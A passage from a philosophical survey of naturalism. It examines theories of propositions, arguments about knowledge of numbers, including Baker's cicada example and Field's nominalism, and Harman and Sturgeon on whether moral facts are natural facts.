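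This seems to me the best reply open to a strict naturalist. It allows belief reports to be true, and if English turns out to work as the platonist says, a naturalist could still adopt Prior's way of speaking for serious purposes. Naturalists must still explain what physical facts make it true that Anna believes snow is white, but they had to explain that already.

In 1912 Bertrand Russell, who had once accepted propositions, suggested another way to avoid them. On his account, Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio relates Othello to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio. If Desdemona does not love Cassio, the belief is false, but there is no false object for Othello to believe. But loving is a relation, and relations may be abstract objects too.

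Quine objected to propositions because nobody could say clearly when two of them were the same. Two sets are the same if they have the same members, but it is unclear whether the proposition that John loves Mary is the same as the proposition that Mary is loved by John. Quine preferred to treat sentences as the things that are true or false. These sentences must include the place and time, because if Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid each believe "It is raining", one may be right and the other wrong.

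Quine did not require the believer to know the language. We can describe Boris's belief with an English sentence whether or not he knows English, and Quine was willing to describe even a mouse's fear of a cat this way. But using sentences instead of propositions doesn't help a strict naturalist much. Linguists' theories imply that "Green umbrellas slithered unwittingly toward Arizona's favorite toaster" was a grammatical English sentence before Balaguer's encyclopedia entry used it as an example, when probably nobody had ever produced it. If such sentences exist, they are types, which are abstract objects. Quine, who also believed in sets, had replaced propositions with abstract objects he thought he understood better.

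Fictionalists accept the platonist's account of what belief reports mean and conclude that the reports are false. In Balaguer's version, "Anna believes that snow is white" is strictly speaking untrue because there are no propositions, but it would be true if there were, and that is good enough for practical purposes. Stephen Yablo compares such talk with figures of speech. If you tell someone to think of Italy as a boot, you can easily explain where Crotone is. People also say that they have butterflies in their stomachs without pretending that any insects are there.

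Fictionalism implies that every report of what anyone believes is literally false, including the report that fictionalists believe fictionalism. Fictionalists can accept this, since they would say that this report is also true for practical purposes. A more serious difficulty is that they cannot say in plain terms what the figure of speech conveys. We can replace the figure of speech about Italy with a description of its coastline. In Anna's case, the fictionalist has to say that something about her makes it appropriate to speak as if she were related to a certain proposition, but this leaves unexplained what that something is. Prior's view has an advantage here, because it lets us answer that she believes that snow is white.

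Stephen Schiffer thinks that there are propositions, but that very little is needed to show this. From "Snow is white" we can infer "It is true that snow is white", and therefore that there is a true proposition. Schiffer allows us to add a kind of thing to any theory if adding it would imply nothing new about anything else. He argues that propositions pass this test, and that we know about them simply by having the concept. But it's not clear why passing the test should be evidence that propositions exist. If adding them implies nothing new about the rest of the world, we might just as well leave them out.

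### How an abstract object could represent anything

If there are propositions, the proposition that snow is white has to be about snow. The English sentence "Snow is white" is about snow because people use it that way. On the traditional view, Anna's thought that snow is white is about snow because its content is that proposition. But the proposition is about snow without anyone using or interpreting it, and it is hard to see how an object outside space and time could be about anything.

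Philosophers have tried to explain this by saying what propositions consist of. Russell once thought that the proposition that Mars is red contains the planet itself and the property of being red. But a list of Mars and redness is neither true nor false. One could instead identify the proposition that John loves Mary with the ordered set ⟨loving, John, Mary⟩. But the same set could equally represent the proposition that Mary loves John, and nothing in the set makes either reading the right one. Robert Stalnaker takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. This has the awkward result that there is only one necessary truth, so anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 believes every theorem of mathematics.

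Jeff Speaks and Mark Richard answer that propositions do not represent anything. On their view, Anna's belief represents snow as being white, and the proposition is just the way she takes things to be. It is true if things are that way. Speaks identifies propositions with properties, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *New Thinking about Propositions* objects that the same approach could be used to show that ordered sets are propositions. In any case, a strict naturalist would have to account for the properties.

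### Propositions as facts or types of act

King, Scott Soames and Peter Hanks instead hold that propositions are about things only because people represent things.

King thinks a proposition is a kind of fact. The proposition that Michael swims is, roughly, the fact that some language has a word for Michael and a word for swimming, joined by a grammatical relation that speakers use to attribute swimming to Michael. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses a coffee mug to illustrate how a fact can be about something. The fact that a mug is on a desk is not about anything, but it could be if, for instance, two colleagues agreed that a mug on the desk means its owner is in the building. On King's view, Anna and Boris can believe the same proposition, that snow is white, because Russian and English both have words for snow and whiteness.

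King accepted that "prior to the existence of language there were no propositions". Perez (2013) criticizes this passage in *The Contingency of Language Causes Problems for King*. King also holds that propositions are what people believe and intend, so on his view nobody could have believed or intended anything before there were languages. That would make it hard to explain how people came to use noises as words. Chisholm's hungry horse raises the same problem, because King has to say either that the horse does not really want to be fed or that its desire is a simpler kind that involves no proposition.

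Soames (2014), in *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, agrees with platonists that theories of language and thought need propositions, but he thinks propositions as traditionally conceived cannot do what those theories require. Michael Dummett had compared a proposition to a tune, which many people can hum at different times and places, and Soames and Hanks hold a similar view. On their view, when Anna and Boris each think of snow as white, they perform mental acts of the same type, and that type is the proposition. Hanks applies the idea to speech in *Structured propositions as types* (2011), where he argues that a sentence expresses a type of action its speaker performs.

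We call an act intelligent when the person who performs it acts intelligently. Similarly, the proposition represents snow as white because anyone who performs an act of that type represents snow as white. The theory also explains how Anna can be related to a proposition, since she only has to think.

Most truths have never occurred to anyone. Hanks answers that a type of act can exist without anyone performing it, like a dive no diver has yet managed. On his view, the type is true or false depending on what someone would represent by performing it. But some mathematical truths are too complicated for any finite mind to think. Soames replies that a proposition can be true of a situation without existing in it, just as people can admire Socrates even though he no longer exists.

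Trenton Merricks doubts that any of this makes representation less mysterious. If the theory cannot explain how Anna can think of snow as white, it treats one kind of representation as basic, as platonists do. That seems right, but a naturalist can hope to explain Anna's ability by what brains do or by what natural selection favoured, while an object with no causes cannot be explained in either way. Collins (2017), in *The redundancy of the act*, objects that the acts add nothing, because we can tell two of these propositions apart only by their concepts and how these combine, as traditional theories already said.

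Despite their starting point, these theories do not avoid abstract objects. Balaguer classes the propositions of King, Soames and Schiffer as abstract objects that came into being because of what people did. Hanks's types do not depend on people for their existence. A strict naturalist could adopt such a theory only by treating talk of types as a convenient way of talking about particular acts, actual and possible. That position would be close to Prior's or the fictionalists'. A liberal naturalist can accept the types as abstract objects.

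### Propositions as God's thoughts

If propositions depend on thinking, and humans don't think enough to account for them all, a theist can suggest that they depend on God's thinking. Craig, in *God and the Platonic Host*, traces this idea to Philo of Alexandria, a first-century Jewish philosopher who compared Plato's realm of Ideas to the plan of a city in an architect's mind. Philosophical Eggs' *A Divine Conceptualist Argument for God's Existence* finds arguments from eternal truths to God in Augustine and Leibniz. Alvin Plantinga revived the idea in 1982, writing that truth must be independent of human thinking but cannot be independent of all thinking by persons.

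Anderson and Welty (2011), in *The Lord of Noncontradiction*, turn this into an argument from the laws of logic, such as the law that no statement is both true and false. With small changes of wording, it runs:

1. The laws of logic are propositions, and they are true in every possible world.
2. Whatever is true in a possible world exists in it, so the laws of logic exist in every possible world.
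3. Propositions are about things in their own right, and only thoughts are about things in that way.
4. So the laws of logic are thoughts.
5. They are not the thoughts of human beings, who might not have existed.
6. So there is a mind that exists in every possible world.

Lorraine Juliano Keller published a related argument in 2018, whose steps Piippo lists in *Does God Exist*. It also starts from the premise that only thoughts are true or false because of what they represent. Keller then argues that there are too few human thoughts to match all the propositions, rather than asking which thoughts exist necessarily. An argument like hers has to answer King and Soames, who agree that representation begins with thinkers but deny that every proposition needs an actual thought. Keller has criticised them in a talk that PhilEvents lists as *Against Naturalised Propositions*.

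The distinction between truth in a world and truth at a world raises a problem for the second step of Anderson and Welty's argument. The law of noncontradiction could be true at every possible world, in that it correctly describes each one, without existing in all of them. Anderson and Welty consider a similar proposal, that a necessary truth is one that could not exist and be false. They reply that "There are propositions" would then be a necessary truth even if propositions might not have existed. This is a good reply to that proposal, but not to the one about truth at a world, because "There are propositions" does not correctly describe a world without propositions and so would not count as necessary.

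The third step is also open to doubt, and *Divine thoughts and Fregean propositional realism* (2014) argues against it. For Frege, propositions are about things in their own right and are not mental events. Anderson and Welty answer that counting them as thoughts is simpler than adding a new category. That is simpler for a theist, who already believes in God, but anyone else has to compare adding propositions with adding a necessarily existing mind that thinks all of them.

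A deeper objection is that the proposal takes content for granted. Anna and Boris each think that snow is white, and so does God. The three acts of thinking have one content, and the puzzle was what that content is. Bozzo objects in *Are Propositions Divine Thoughts?* that if the content is God's thought, then Anna's thought either is identical to God's or contains a part of God's mind. The theist might reply that Anna's thought merely has the same content as God's. But if two thoughts can have the same content without sharing a part, then Anna's and Boris's thoughts can too, and God is not needed to explain what they have in common.

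Anderson and Welty themselves distinguish a person's thoughts from their content when they explain why nobody else could have your thoughts. Welty (2019) relies on the same distinction in *Do Divine Conceptualist Accounts Fail?* to answer William Lane Craig. Craig had objected that some propositions would be private to God, because God thinks "I am the God of Israel", which no human being could truly think. Welty replies that we can think the same proposition from another point of view. Elsewhere he allows that two of God's thoughts may have the same propositional content, in which case either will serve as the proposition. These replies are sensible, but they suggest that the content is distinct from God's thinking of it.

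Other objections seem easier to meet. One is that God would have to think every false proposition, but Welty says God can conceive of something without believing it. Graham Oppy complained that God would have bawdy, malicious and silly thoughts. Craig's example of a silly thought is that some number is identical to the Taj Mahal. Welty answers that an omniscient God knows about all the malicious thoughts people have, and that knowing about them does not make God malicious.

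Properties are more of a problem. Some theists hold that God creates abstract objects, including properties. But to create the property of being powerful, God would already have to be powerful. Craig calls this the bootstrapping objection. It seems to apply equally if properties are God's thoughts, because God would need to be able to think before the property of being able to think existed. One can answer that God could be powerful and able to think even if there were no properties. Craig points out that this removes the reason for believing in properties at all, since a ball might likewise be red without there being a property of redness.

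Welty admits that he avoids the objection only because he has no theory of properties. He identifies propositions and possible worlds with God's thoughts but leaves properties out, partly because thoughts do not seem able to do what properties do. What a strange device can do, for example, depends on its properties and not on what anyone thinks about it. Davis (2011), in *God and the Platonic Horde*, also defends only a limited version of the view, which he finds plausible for propositions. But a theist who limits the view in this way still needs another account of what it is for God to be powerful or for snow to be white.

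### A theist who denies abstract objects

Craig concludes, partly for religious reasons, that theists should not believe in abstract objects. The Gospel of John says that all things came into being through the Word, and the Nicene Creed calls God the maker of all things visible and invisible. If numbers and propositions exist independently of God, there are infinitely many things that God did not make. Craig thinks theists can still hold that propositions are God's thoughts, but he prefers to treat talk of abstract objects as figurative, as Yablo does. He finds the same idea in C. S. Lewis, who described mathematicians' equations as no less metaphorical than stories about two-dimensional creatures.

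Peter van Inwagen, another theist, accepts abstract objects and denies that they threaten God's independence. So theists disagree about propositions in much the same ways as naturalists. Welty thinks his dispute with Craig is smaller than it looks, because both believe in God and in God's thinking, and they differ only over whether that thinking should count as propositions. But if Craig's reading of belief reports works, atheists can use it too, and then there is no argument for God's existence from the belief Anna and Boris share.

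## Prime numbers and cicadas: knowing about objects that cause nothing

Mathematics gives platonists another argument. There are infinitely many prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. If that is true, numbers exist, and they seem no more physical or mental than propositions. But no number has ever affected anyone's brain, so it is hard to see how mathematicians could have learned about them.

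### Benacerraf's problem and Field's version

The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this difficulty in "Mathematical Truth" (1973). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* explains that he set two conditions on any account of mathematical truth. First, mathematical sentences should work as other sentences do. Benacerraf compared "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". The first sentence requires cities to exist, so the second should require numbers to exist. Second, the account should fit a reasonable theory of knowledge. Benacerraf thought people can know about a thing only if they have some causal connection with it, and nobody has a causal connection with a number.

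Few philosophers still accept this causal theory. Clarke-Doane (2016) points out in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory, meant it only for empirical knowledge and later gave it up. People know that all copper conducts electricity, including copper that has never affected any of them.

In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem so that it did not depend on a theory of knowledge. He lets platonists assume that numbers exist, that standard mathematics describes them correctly, and that there are good reasons to believe in them. He asks why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts so well. Proof explains part of the match, because a valid proof leads from true axioms only to true theorems, but it does not explain why mathematicians accept true axioms. Field thinks that if the match seems impossible to explain even in principle, this undermines belief in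 numbers, whatever other reasons there are for it.

Field asks platonists for an account of mathematical knowledge comparable to the one scientists can now give of vision, which explains how light from a glass affects the retina and why natural selection favoured accurate eyes. He doesn't demand a finished explanation, since people reasonably trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how vision worked. He also doesn't ask platonists to persuade sceptics, because the account of vision itself relies on observation and would not persuade someone who doubts all observation.

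Propositions raise the same problem. Anna can learn that snow is white by looking at snow. Platonists also claim to know that there is a proposition she shares with Boris, and that it differs from the proposition that snow is cold. If propositions cause nothing, platonists need to explain why their beliefs about propositions are accurate. Clarke-Doane adds that the problem arises wherever truths are independent of us and seem to have no influence on our beliefs, even if no strange objects are involved. This is why philosophers also raise it about morality.

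### Why science seems to need numbers

Frege thought arithmetic must be more than a game with symbols because people can apply it to the world, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Platonism*. Quine and Putnam turned this thought into what philosophers call the indispensability argument:

1. We should believe in the things that our best scientific theories cannot do without.
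2. Those theories cannot do without numbers and other mathematical objects.
3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

According to Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies varies with the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Products and squares are operations on numbers. Quine thought it dishonest to believe in electrons because physics requires them while refusing to believe in numbers, which physics also requires. This argument is awkward for strict naturalists, since they usually appeal to science to decide what exists.

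They can reply that numbers serve only as labels. A rock that weighs 5 kilograms also weighs about 11 pounds, and neither number makes it heavy. The philosopher Alan Baker therefore looked for a case in which mathematics helps explain a physical fact instead of just describing it.

### Baker's cicadas

Periodical cicadas of the genus *Magicicada* live underground in the eastern United States for 13 or 17 years, depending on the species. They then emerge together in enormous numbers, mate and die within weeks. In 2005 Baker asked why both periods are prime.

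Suppose that the cicadas once had predators that also appeared at regular intervals. The table gives the number of years between meetings if predator and cicada start in the same year. The 12-year cicada is imaginary.

| Predator's cycle | 12-year cicada | 13-year cicada | 17-year cicada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 26 | 34 |
| 3 years | 12 | 39 | 51 |
| 4 years | 12 | 52 | 68 |
| 5 years | 60 | 65 | 85 |
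| 6 years | 12 | 78 | 102 |
| 7 years | 84 | 91 | 119 |

The 12-year cicada meets four of these six predators every time it emerges. Each entry is the lowest common multiple of the two cycles, the smallest number that both divide exactly. It is a theorem that the lowest common multiple of two numbers reaches its maximum, their product, only when they share no factor above 1. A prime shares no such factor with any smaller number. Baker concludes that if biology limited some cicadas to cycles of 14 to 18 years, natural selection would favour 17. In *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, Baker (2009) defends this explanation as one of several "indispensable mathematical explanations of purely physical phenomena".

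The table's results depend on the predators and cicadas starting in the same year. If 2-year predators appear in even years and 12-year cicadas in odd years, they never meet. Averaged over all starting years, a cicada of any cycle length meets a 2-year predator at half of its emergences. A 12-year cicada meets it every time or never, while a 13-year cicada meets it every other time. So a prime cycle doesn't reduce the average danger. It would help only if something tended to synchronize predators with the cicadas, as might happen if predators that appeared in the same years as cicadas ate well and multiplied.

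Being prime may not be the right property either. If the only predators had cycles of 2 and 3 years, the cicadas would need a cycle length divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Between 12 and 18, only 13 and 17 qualify, but 25 would have worked equally well and is not prime.

Sorin Bangu objects that Baker assumes what he wants to show, because "the cycle is prime" is already a statement about a number. Baker could start instead from the fact that seventeen years pass between emergences. Frege showed how to say such things without naming a number. "There are two moons" means that there is a moon and another moon, and that every moon is one of these. But Frege's method also helps Baker's opponents, who can work out year by year when any given predator meets any given cicada.

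The theorem still shows why the result holds for every such pair of calendars. The University of Melbourne's *Prime time for cicadas* argues that this would be hard to understand if people had invented mathematics. It would be like saying that planets move as they do because of how we describe them in English. But someone who denies that numbers exist need not say that our inventions affect insects. Cicadas lived or died because of which animals were around in which years, and the theorem may be our way of seeing a pattern in those facts. I find this more plausible than the claim that cicadas' survival is evidence for objects outside space and time.

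### What biologists have found

The biological evidence for Baker's explanation is weak. Simon, Cooley and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in the Evolution and Ecology of 13- and 17-Year Periodical Cicadas*, report that biologists know of no predators with a strict cycle of this kind. One mathematical model instead assumes predators whose numbers rise roughly every two or three years. *The emergence of prime numbers as the result of evolutionary strategy* presents another, in which mutations alter cycle lengths and prime cycles evolve. These models show that prime cycles could evolve under certain assumptions, but not that the cicadas' cycles actually evolved that way. Some *Magicicada* emerge four years early or late, after 9 or 21 years, neither of which is prime. The only other known periodical cicadas live in India and Fiji and have cycles of four and eight years.

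A rival theory explains the prime cycles by interbreeding among cicadas rather than by predators. If populations with different cycles interbreed, their offspring may emerge in between, in numbers too small to survive the birds. Prime cycles would make such interbreeding rare. Where 13-year and 17-year cicadas both live, they emerge together only once in 221 years. Toivonen and Fromhage (2020), in *Hybridization selects for prime‐numbered life cycles in Magicicada*, compared all cycles from 10 to 20 years. Prime cycles coincided with others less often when every population started in the same year. With random starting years, they had this advantage only if something occasionally synchronized many populations, such as a harsh period that delayed them all. Simon and colleagues add that more than a century of mapped records contains no sign of the intermediate cycles that interbreeding should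 produce.

Periodical cicadas may time their emergence in four-year steps. Sota (2022), in *Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas*, proposes that a young cicada that has reached a critical weight by the age of 8, 12, 16 or 20 emerges the following year, while one that is still too light waits four more years. The usual cycles would then be 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 years and 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 years, and 13-year cicadas would differ from 17-year cicadas by growing faster.

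Kyoto University's *Making the weight in four years* (2025) describes a field test in which researchers dug up 17-year cicadas aged 11 to 16 in autumn and checked their eyes, which turn from white to red before the spring in which they emerge. Almost all the 16-year-olds had red eyes, and so did a small but substantial share of the 12-year-olds. Those red-eyed 12-year-olds were heavier than the rest of their age group. At other ages nearly all had white eyes, even the heavy ones. This fits Sota's hypothesis well, though nobody has found the clock that would count the four years.

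A counting mechanism doesn't explain why 13- and 17-year cycles became usual rather than 9- and 21-year ones, so natural selection may still have favored primes. But growth rates and climate might explain the cycle lengths instead, in which case it is a coincidence that both numbers are prime. Baker's argument depends on an explanation that scientists have good reason to accept, and selection for primes is still a conjecture.

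### Physics without numbers

Field answers the indispensability argument by denying its second premise. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980) he restated Newton's theory of gravity using only relations among points of space and time. For example, one can say that a point lies between two others, or that the gap between one pair of points equals the gap between another pair, instead of saying that two points are 5 metres apart. He treated the strength of gravity in a similar way. If the points obey suitable axioms, one can prove that numbers would represent them correctly, which explains why physicists can safely calculate with numbers. Field argued that adding mathematics to such a theory yields no new conclusions about the physical world, so mathematics could be useful without being true.

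His theory requires infinitely many points, which he counts as physical. That is reasonable if a gravitational field has a strength at each point, but some critics think he has only exchanged one infinity of strange objects for another. David Malament objected that quantum mechanics is much harder to restate, because it represents a system's state in a mathematical space whose points are not places. Stewart Shapiro raised the subtler objection that some statements about Field's points can be proved only with mathematics. Field can reply that these statements followed from his theory all along, but logicians usually define "followed" in terms of sets, which are abstract objects.

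Nobody has restated all of modern physics in Field's way. A naturalist might instead look for something physical for arithmetic to be about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which "2 + 3 = 5" means that pushing a pile of two things together with a pile of three makes a pile of five. But if there are only finitely many things to put in piles, the view cannot account for there being infinitely many primes. Field's partial success matters more because it makes it credible that numbers help us describe a world that would be the same without them.

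If the programme fails, platonists have a reason to believe in numbers, but they still have to explain why their beliefs about numbers are accurate. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane warns against confusing this justification with the explanation. One possible explanation, suggested by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is that people evolved to believe 2 + 3 = 5 because it is true and those who believed otherwise would have died. However, someone who sees two lions enter a cave, and then three more, needs to know only that five lions are inside. That is a fact about lions, and the lions would be just as dangerous if there were no numbers.

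### If every consistent theory is true of something

Balaguer developed "full-blooded" platonism, which he thinks can answer Field. On this view, all the mathematical objects that could exist do exist, so every consistent mathematical theory describes some of them. Mathematicians then don't need to detect these objects to describe them correctly. They only need to avoid contradicting themselves. Field agrees that this would explain their success. Schiffer's view that having the concept of a proposition is enough for knowing about propositions has a similar attraction.

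Balaguer's platonism differs from ordinary platonism on questions such as whether there is a set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. The standard axioms don't settle this question. Ordinary platonists think it has one right answer, which nobody may be able to discover. Balaguer's platonist thinks the answer is "yes" for some collections of sets that fit the axioms and "no" for others. Clarke-Doane writes in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem* that views of this kind are increasingly influential.

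Balaguer's view still requires knowledge of which theories are consistent, and that question seems to have a single right answer, which people can get wrong. Kurt Gödel's work implies that if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains so when one adds the false statement that it is inconsistent. On Balaguer's view, the resulting theory would also describe some objects. But either a contradiction follows from ordinary arithmetic or none does. Balaguer therefore reduces Field's problem but does not remove it. Years of failing to find a contradiction are some evidence that there is none, whereas ordinary platonists have no comparable evidence for choosing one consistent theory over another.

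### What the demand for explanation asks for

Clarke-Doane doubts that there is a clear problem to solve. He considers whether an explanation of our accuracy might have to show that our beliefs are *safe* or that they are *sensitive*. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false one by the same method. It is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped at three, and it happens to be three. Your belief about the time is neither safe nor sensitive, since at ten past you would still have believed it was three.

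Mathematical beliefs could be unsafe if the truths might easily have been different, but these truths could not have been different at all. They could also be unsafe if we might easily have believed something else. Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made our simplest mathematical beliefs almost inevitable, and that the rest follow from these by the kind of reasoning scientists use. He admits this is speculative, because evolution more clearly favours beliefs about lions than beliefs about pure numbers.

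Sensitivity is easier to establish. The conditional "if 17 had not been prime, we would not have believed that it was" is automatically true on the standard account of such conditionals, because 17 could not have failed to be prime. Field replies that we can sensibly ask what would follow if an axiom were false. Clarke-Doane answers that this test would also threaten ordinary beliefs, because we would still have believed in cars even if, impossibly, atoms arranged like a car had not made up a car.

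Calling the match a massive coincidence does not help either. If a mathematical truth has a probability of 1, and the probability that we believe it is close to 1, then the probability that we believe it and are right is also close to 1. Clarke-Doane proposes a general principle, Modal Security, that evidence which doesn't show our beliefs of some kind to be false can undermine all of them only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) note in *Modal Security* that John Pollock's original definition of such undermining evidence may already imply this principle.

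Clarke-Doane tests the principle on a machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. You have no other beliefs about validity, and you accept its last five verdicts, all "valid". You then learn that the machine was stuck on "valid". You should stop relying on those verdicts, even though a valid sentence could not have been invalid and the stuck machine would not easily have given another answer. Clarke-Doane argues that your beliefs about validity were still not safe, because the machine could easily have examined an invalid sentence and called it valid.

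But suppose someone had fixed the five sentences long in advance, so that the machine could not easily have examined any others. Clarke-Doane would say that learning the machine was stuck then gives you no reason to drop your beliefs. That seems wrong to me, because the verdicts still have nothing to do with whether the sentences are valid. If I am right, Field's challenge survives, but its defenders need to explain what "having to do with" means when it cannot mean causing, and there is no agreed explanation. *Our reliability is in principle explainable* (Baras 2020) argues instead that an explanation of the kind Field wants is possible.

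### Whether God would explain the match

A theist can answer Field directly. God knows all mathematical truths and wanted creatures who could understand the world. God therefore gave us minds to which true axioms seem obvious, perhaps by choosing laws under which such minds would evolve. Our beliefs match the facts because God arranged it, although numbers have no effect on us. The theist has to allow for mistakes, such as the principle about sets that Frege accepted as a law of logic until Russell derived a contradiction from it, but God might have made us reliable but not infallible.

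If numbers exist independently of God, however, they have no effect on God either, yet God's beliefs match them, as ours do. The theist may say that God is all-knowing by nature, so the match could not have failed. But Clarke-Doane's platonist already says something similar about us, that mathematical truths are necessary and our beliefs about them nearly inevitable. If necessity is enough to explain God's knowledge, it is unclear why we need God to answer Field's challenge to human knowledge. If it is not enough, God's knowledge needs explaining too.

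Human beings are animals with a history, so it would be odd for their insight into numbers to be a brute fact. Levine found a brute link between nerve fibres and pain odd in much the same way. A perfect being's knowledge might more plausibly be basic. Theism may therefore leave a less puzzling brute fact than platonism without God, but it does not explain how anyone, including God, could know about objects that cause nothing.

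Theists can close this gap by holding that numbers are God's thoughts, as some do with propositions. God would then know about numbers by knowing God's own mind. This answer is better, but it gives up platonism and raises the question of why God thinks of 17 as prime. If God thinks this because 17 is prime, the fact seems to come before the thought. If 17 is prime because God thinks so, the theist must explain why God could not have thought otherwise.

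Field doesn't need to explain why our mathematical beliefs match the facts about numbers, because he thinks there are no numbers. In his view, mathematicians agree because they reason from shared axioms, and their results are useful because mathematics never leads from truths about the physical world to falsehoods about it. The theistic explanation can therefore appeal only to someone who already has a good reason to believe in abstract objects and finds Balaguer's and Clarke-Doane's answers inadequate.

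## The burning cat: whether moral facts are natural facts

Numbers affect nobody's brain, but physicists use them to explain what they observe, which is some reason to believe in them. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Ethics and observation* (1977) that moral facts seem to lack even this support. If you turned a corner and saw children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire, you would see at once that this was wrong, without having to work it out. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, thinks just as quickly, "There goes a proton." Harman asks what explains each judgement.

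The proton that caused the trail helps explain the physicist's judgement, as do the physicist's training and theories. To explain your judgement, we need to mention the children, the cat, the fire and your moral outlook, but whether burning the cat really is wrong seems to make no difference. Your judgement therefore seems to be evidence only about you, unlike the physicist's, which is evidence of protons.

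Harman grants that no observation is free of theory. Even to see children burning a cat, you must know something about children, cats and fire. He also grants that people test moral principles against particular cases. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or one should save the five, which supports the principle that it is better for one person to die than five. The principle fails when the doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy one for their organs. But these tests compare a principle with our reactions to a case, and wrongness doesn't seem to help explain the reactions. Even if the children burn the cat because it is wrong, Harman thinks their *belief* that it is wrong is what moves them.

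He did not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen never explain what anyone observes, but they exist, because they consist of facts about particular Americans. Similarly, if scientists could explain colour vision by surfaces, light and nervous systems, we would conclude that colours consist of such things, not that nothing is coloured. Moral facts might consist of facts about people's interests. It is hard to say how, since the interests of the patient in Room 306 conflict with those of the other five patients.

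### Sturgeon's reply and Harman's answer

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain a great deal. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his test: if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. Without his moral depravity, for example, Hitler would not have had millions of Jews murdered. If American slavery had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly. If the children had not been acting wrongly, you would not have thought they were. Moral facts supervene on natural facts, so for the act not to be wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as washing the cat.

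Some moral judgements fail this test. Someone who hates children and disapproves of all their fun would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act does not explain that person's judgement.

Harman might prefer to ask whether you would still have condemned the children if they had done exactly the same thing and it had *not* been wrong. Presumably you would. Sturgeon agrees but thinks the physicist is no better off. If her theory were so mistaken that such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw one. Harman takes her background theory for granted, and Sturgeon sees no reason not to do the same for our belief that cruelty is wrong.

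Harman answered in 1986 that the test is too easy to pass. Epiphenomenalists think that pain has no effects, but they can agree that if you had not been in pain, you would not have cried out, because the brain state that causes both would have been missing. So passing the test doesn't show that wrongness has any effects. Harman wanted an account of *how* the wrongness of burning a cat could lead someone to believe that it is wrong, comparable to the physicist's account of how a proton produces a trail that reflects light into her eye.

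A naturalist can say that the wrongness consists in the cruelty, which people can see. But then the cruelty alone seems to explain why people believe the act is wrong. In an example from lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. If her keeping her word explains his belief, her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation.

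One reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example about causes in general. A pigeon that pecks at anything red is shown a crimson tile and pecks at it. The tile's being red explains this better than its being crimson, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Likewise, many other good deeds might have convinced Charles. In David Brink's example, racial oppression explains the protests in apartheid South Africa better than a list of particular laws and beatings does, because other laws and beatings would also have caused protests.

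In *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, Cline (2015) accepts that oppression causes protests but doubts that this helps Sturgeon. "Oppressive", "cruel" and "kind" seem both to describe and to evaluate, whereas "good" and "wrong" only evaluate. Cline draws on Pekka Väyrynen's view that the evaluation is not part of what "oppressive" means. Listeners infer it because they know speakers generally disapprove of oppression. If so, oppression can cause protests without any evaluative fact causing anything. The examples that remain, such as the claim that Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize, are much less convincing. A naturalist can still identify badness with some property we can describe in other terms, but Sturgeon wanted to avoid that.

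If Sturgeon is right that moral facts have physical effects, the causal argument for physicalism applies to them, and they must be wholly made up of the physical. He would welcome this conclusion, but philosophers who think moral facts are not natural would be less likely to. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, nevertheless urges these philosophers to stay open to the idea that moral properties have effects.

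### Moore's open question

If moral facts are natural facts, we should be able to say which ones they are. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that no answer could be right. Anyone who understands the question "Given that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" knows the answer, so the question is closed. But someone can understand "Given that this is pleasant, is it good?" and still doubt the answer, which makes it an open question. Moore thought it would stay open whichever natural property replaced pleasantness, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

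Harman points out that Moore's argument would also prove that water is not H2O, since whether water is H2O is an open question to anyone who knows no chemistry. So Moore shows at most that "good" does not *mean* the same as "pleasant", and a naturalist can still hold that goodness is identical to some natural property and that this identity is known a posteriori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reports that this is now the common view.

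Some naturalists think Moore failed even to refute definitions of "good". William Frankena objected in 1939 that anyone who sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant" will regard the question as closed, so Moore assumes what he needs to prove. Moore's defenders can answer that the question *seems* open to competent speakers, which is some evidence that it is. But Michael Smith argues that a correct definition may be far from obvious, since otherwise philosophers could never learn anything by analysing a concept.

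More recent versions of the argument are about facts instead of words. Derek Parfit held that facts about how the world is cannot be the same as facts about what matters, and David Enoch says that the two are "just too different". Mark Schroeder thinks they seem different because concepts such as "ought", "good" and "reason" have many logical links with one another but none with the concepts we use in science. The two could seem different for this reason even if having a reason to do something consists in its helping to satisfy one of your desires. His reply resembles the physicalist's claim that phenomenal concepts make experience seem non-physical. Like that claim, it shows how naturalism could be true despite appearances but gives no reason to think that it is true.

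### Boyd's account of goodness

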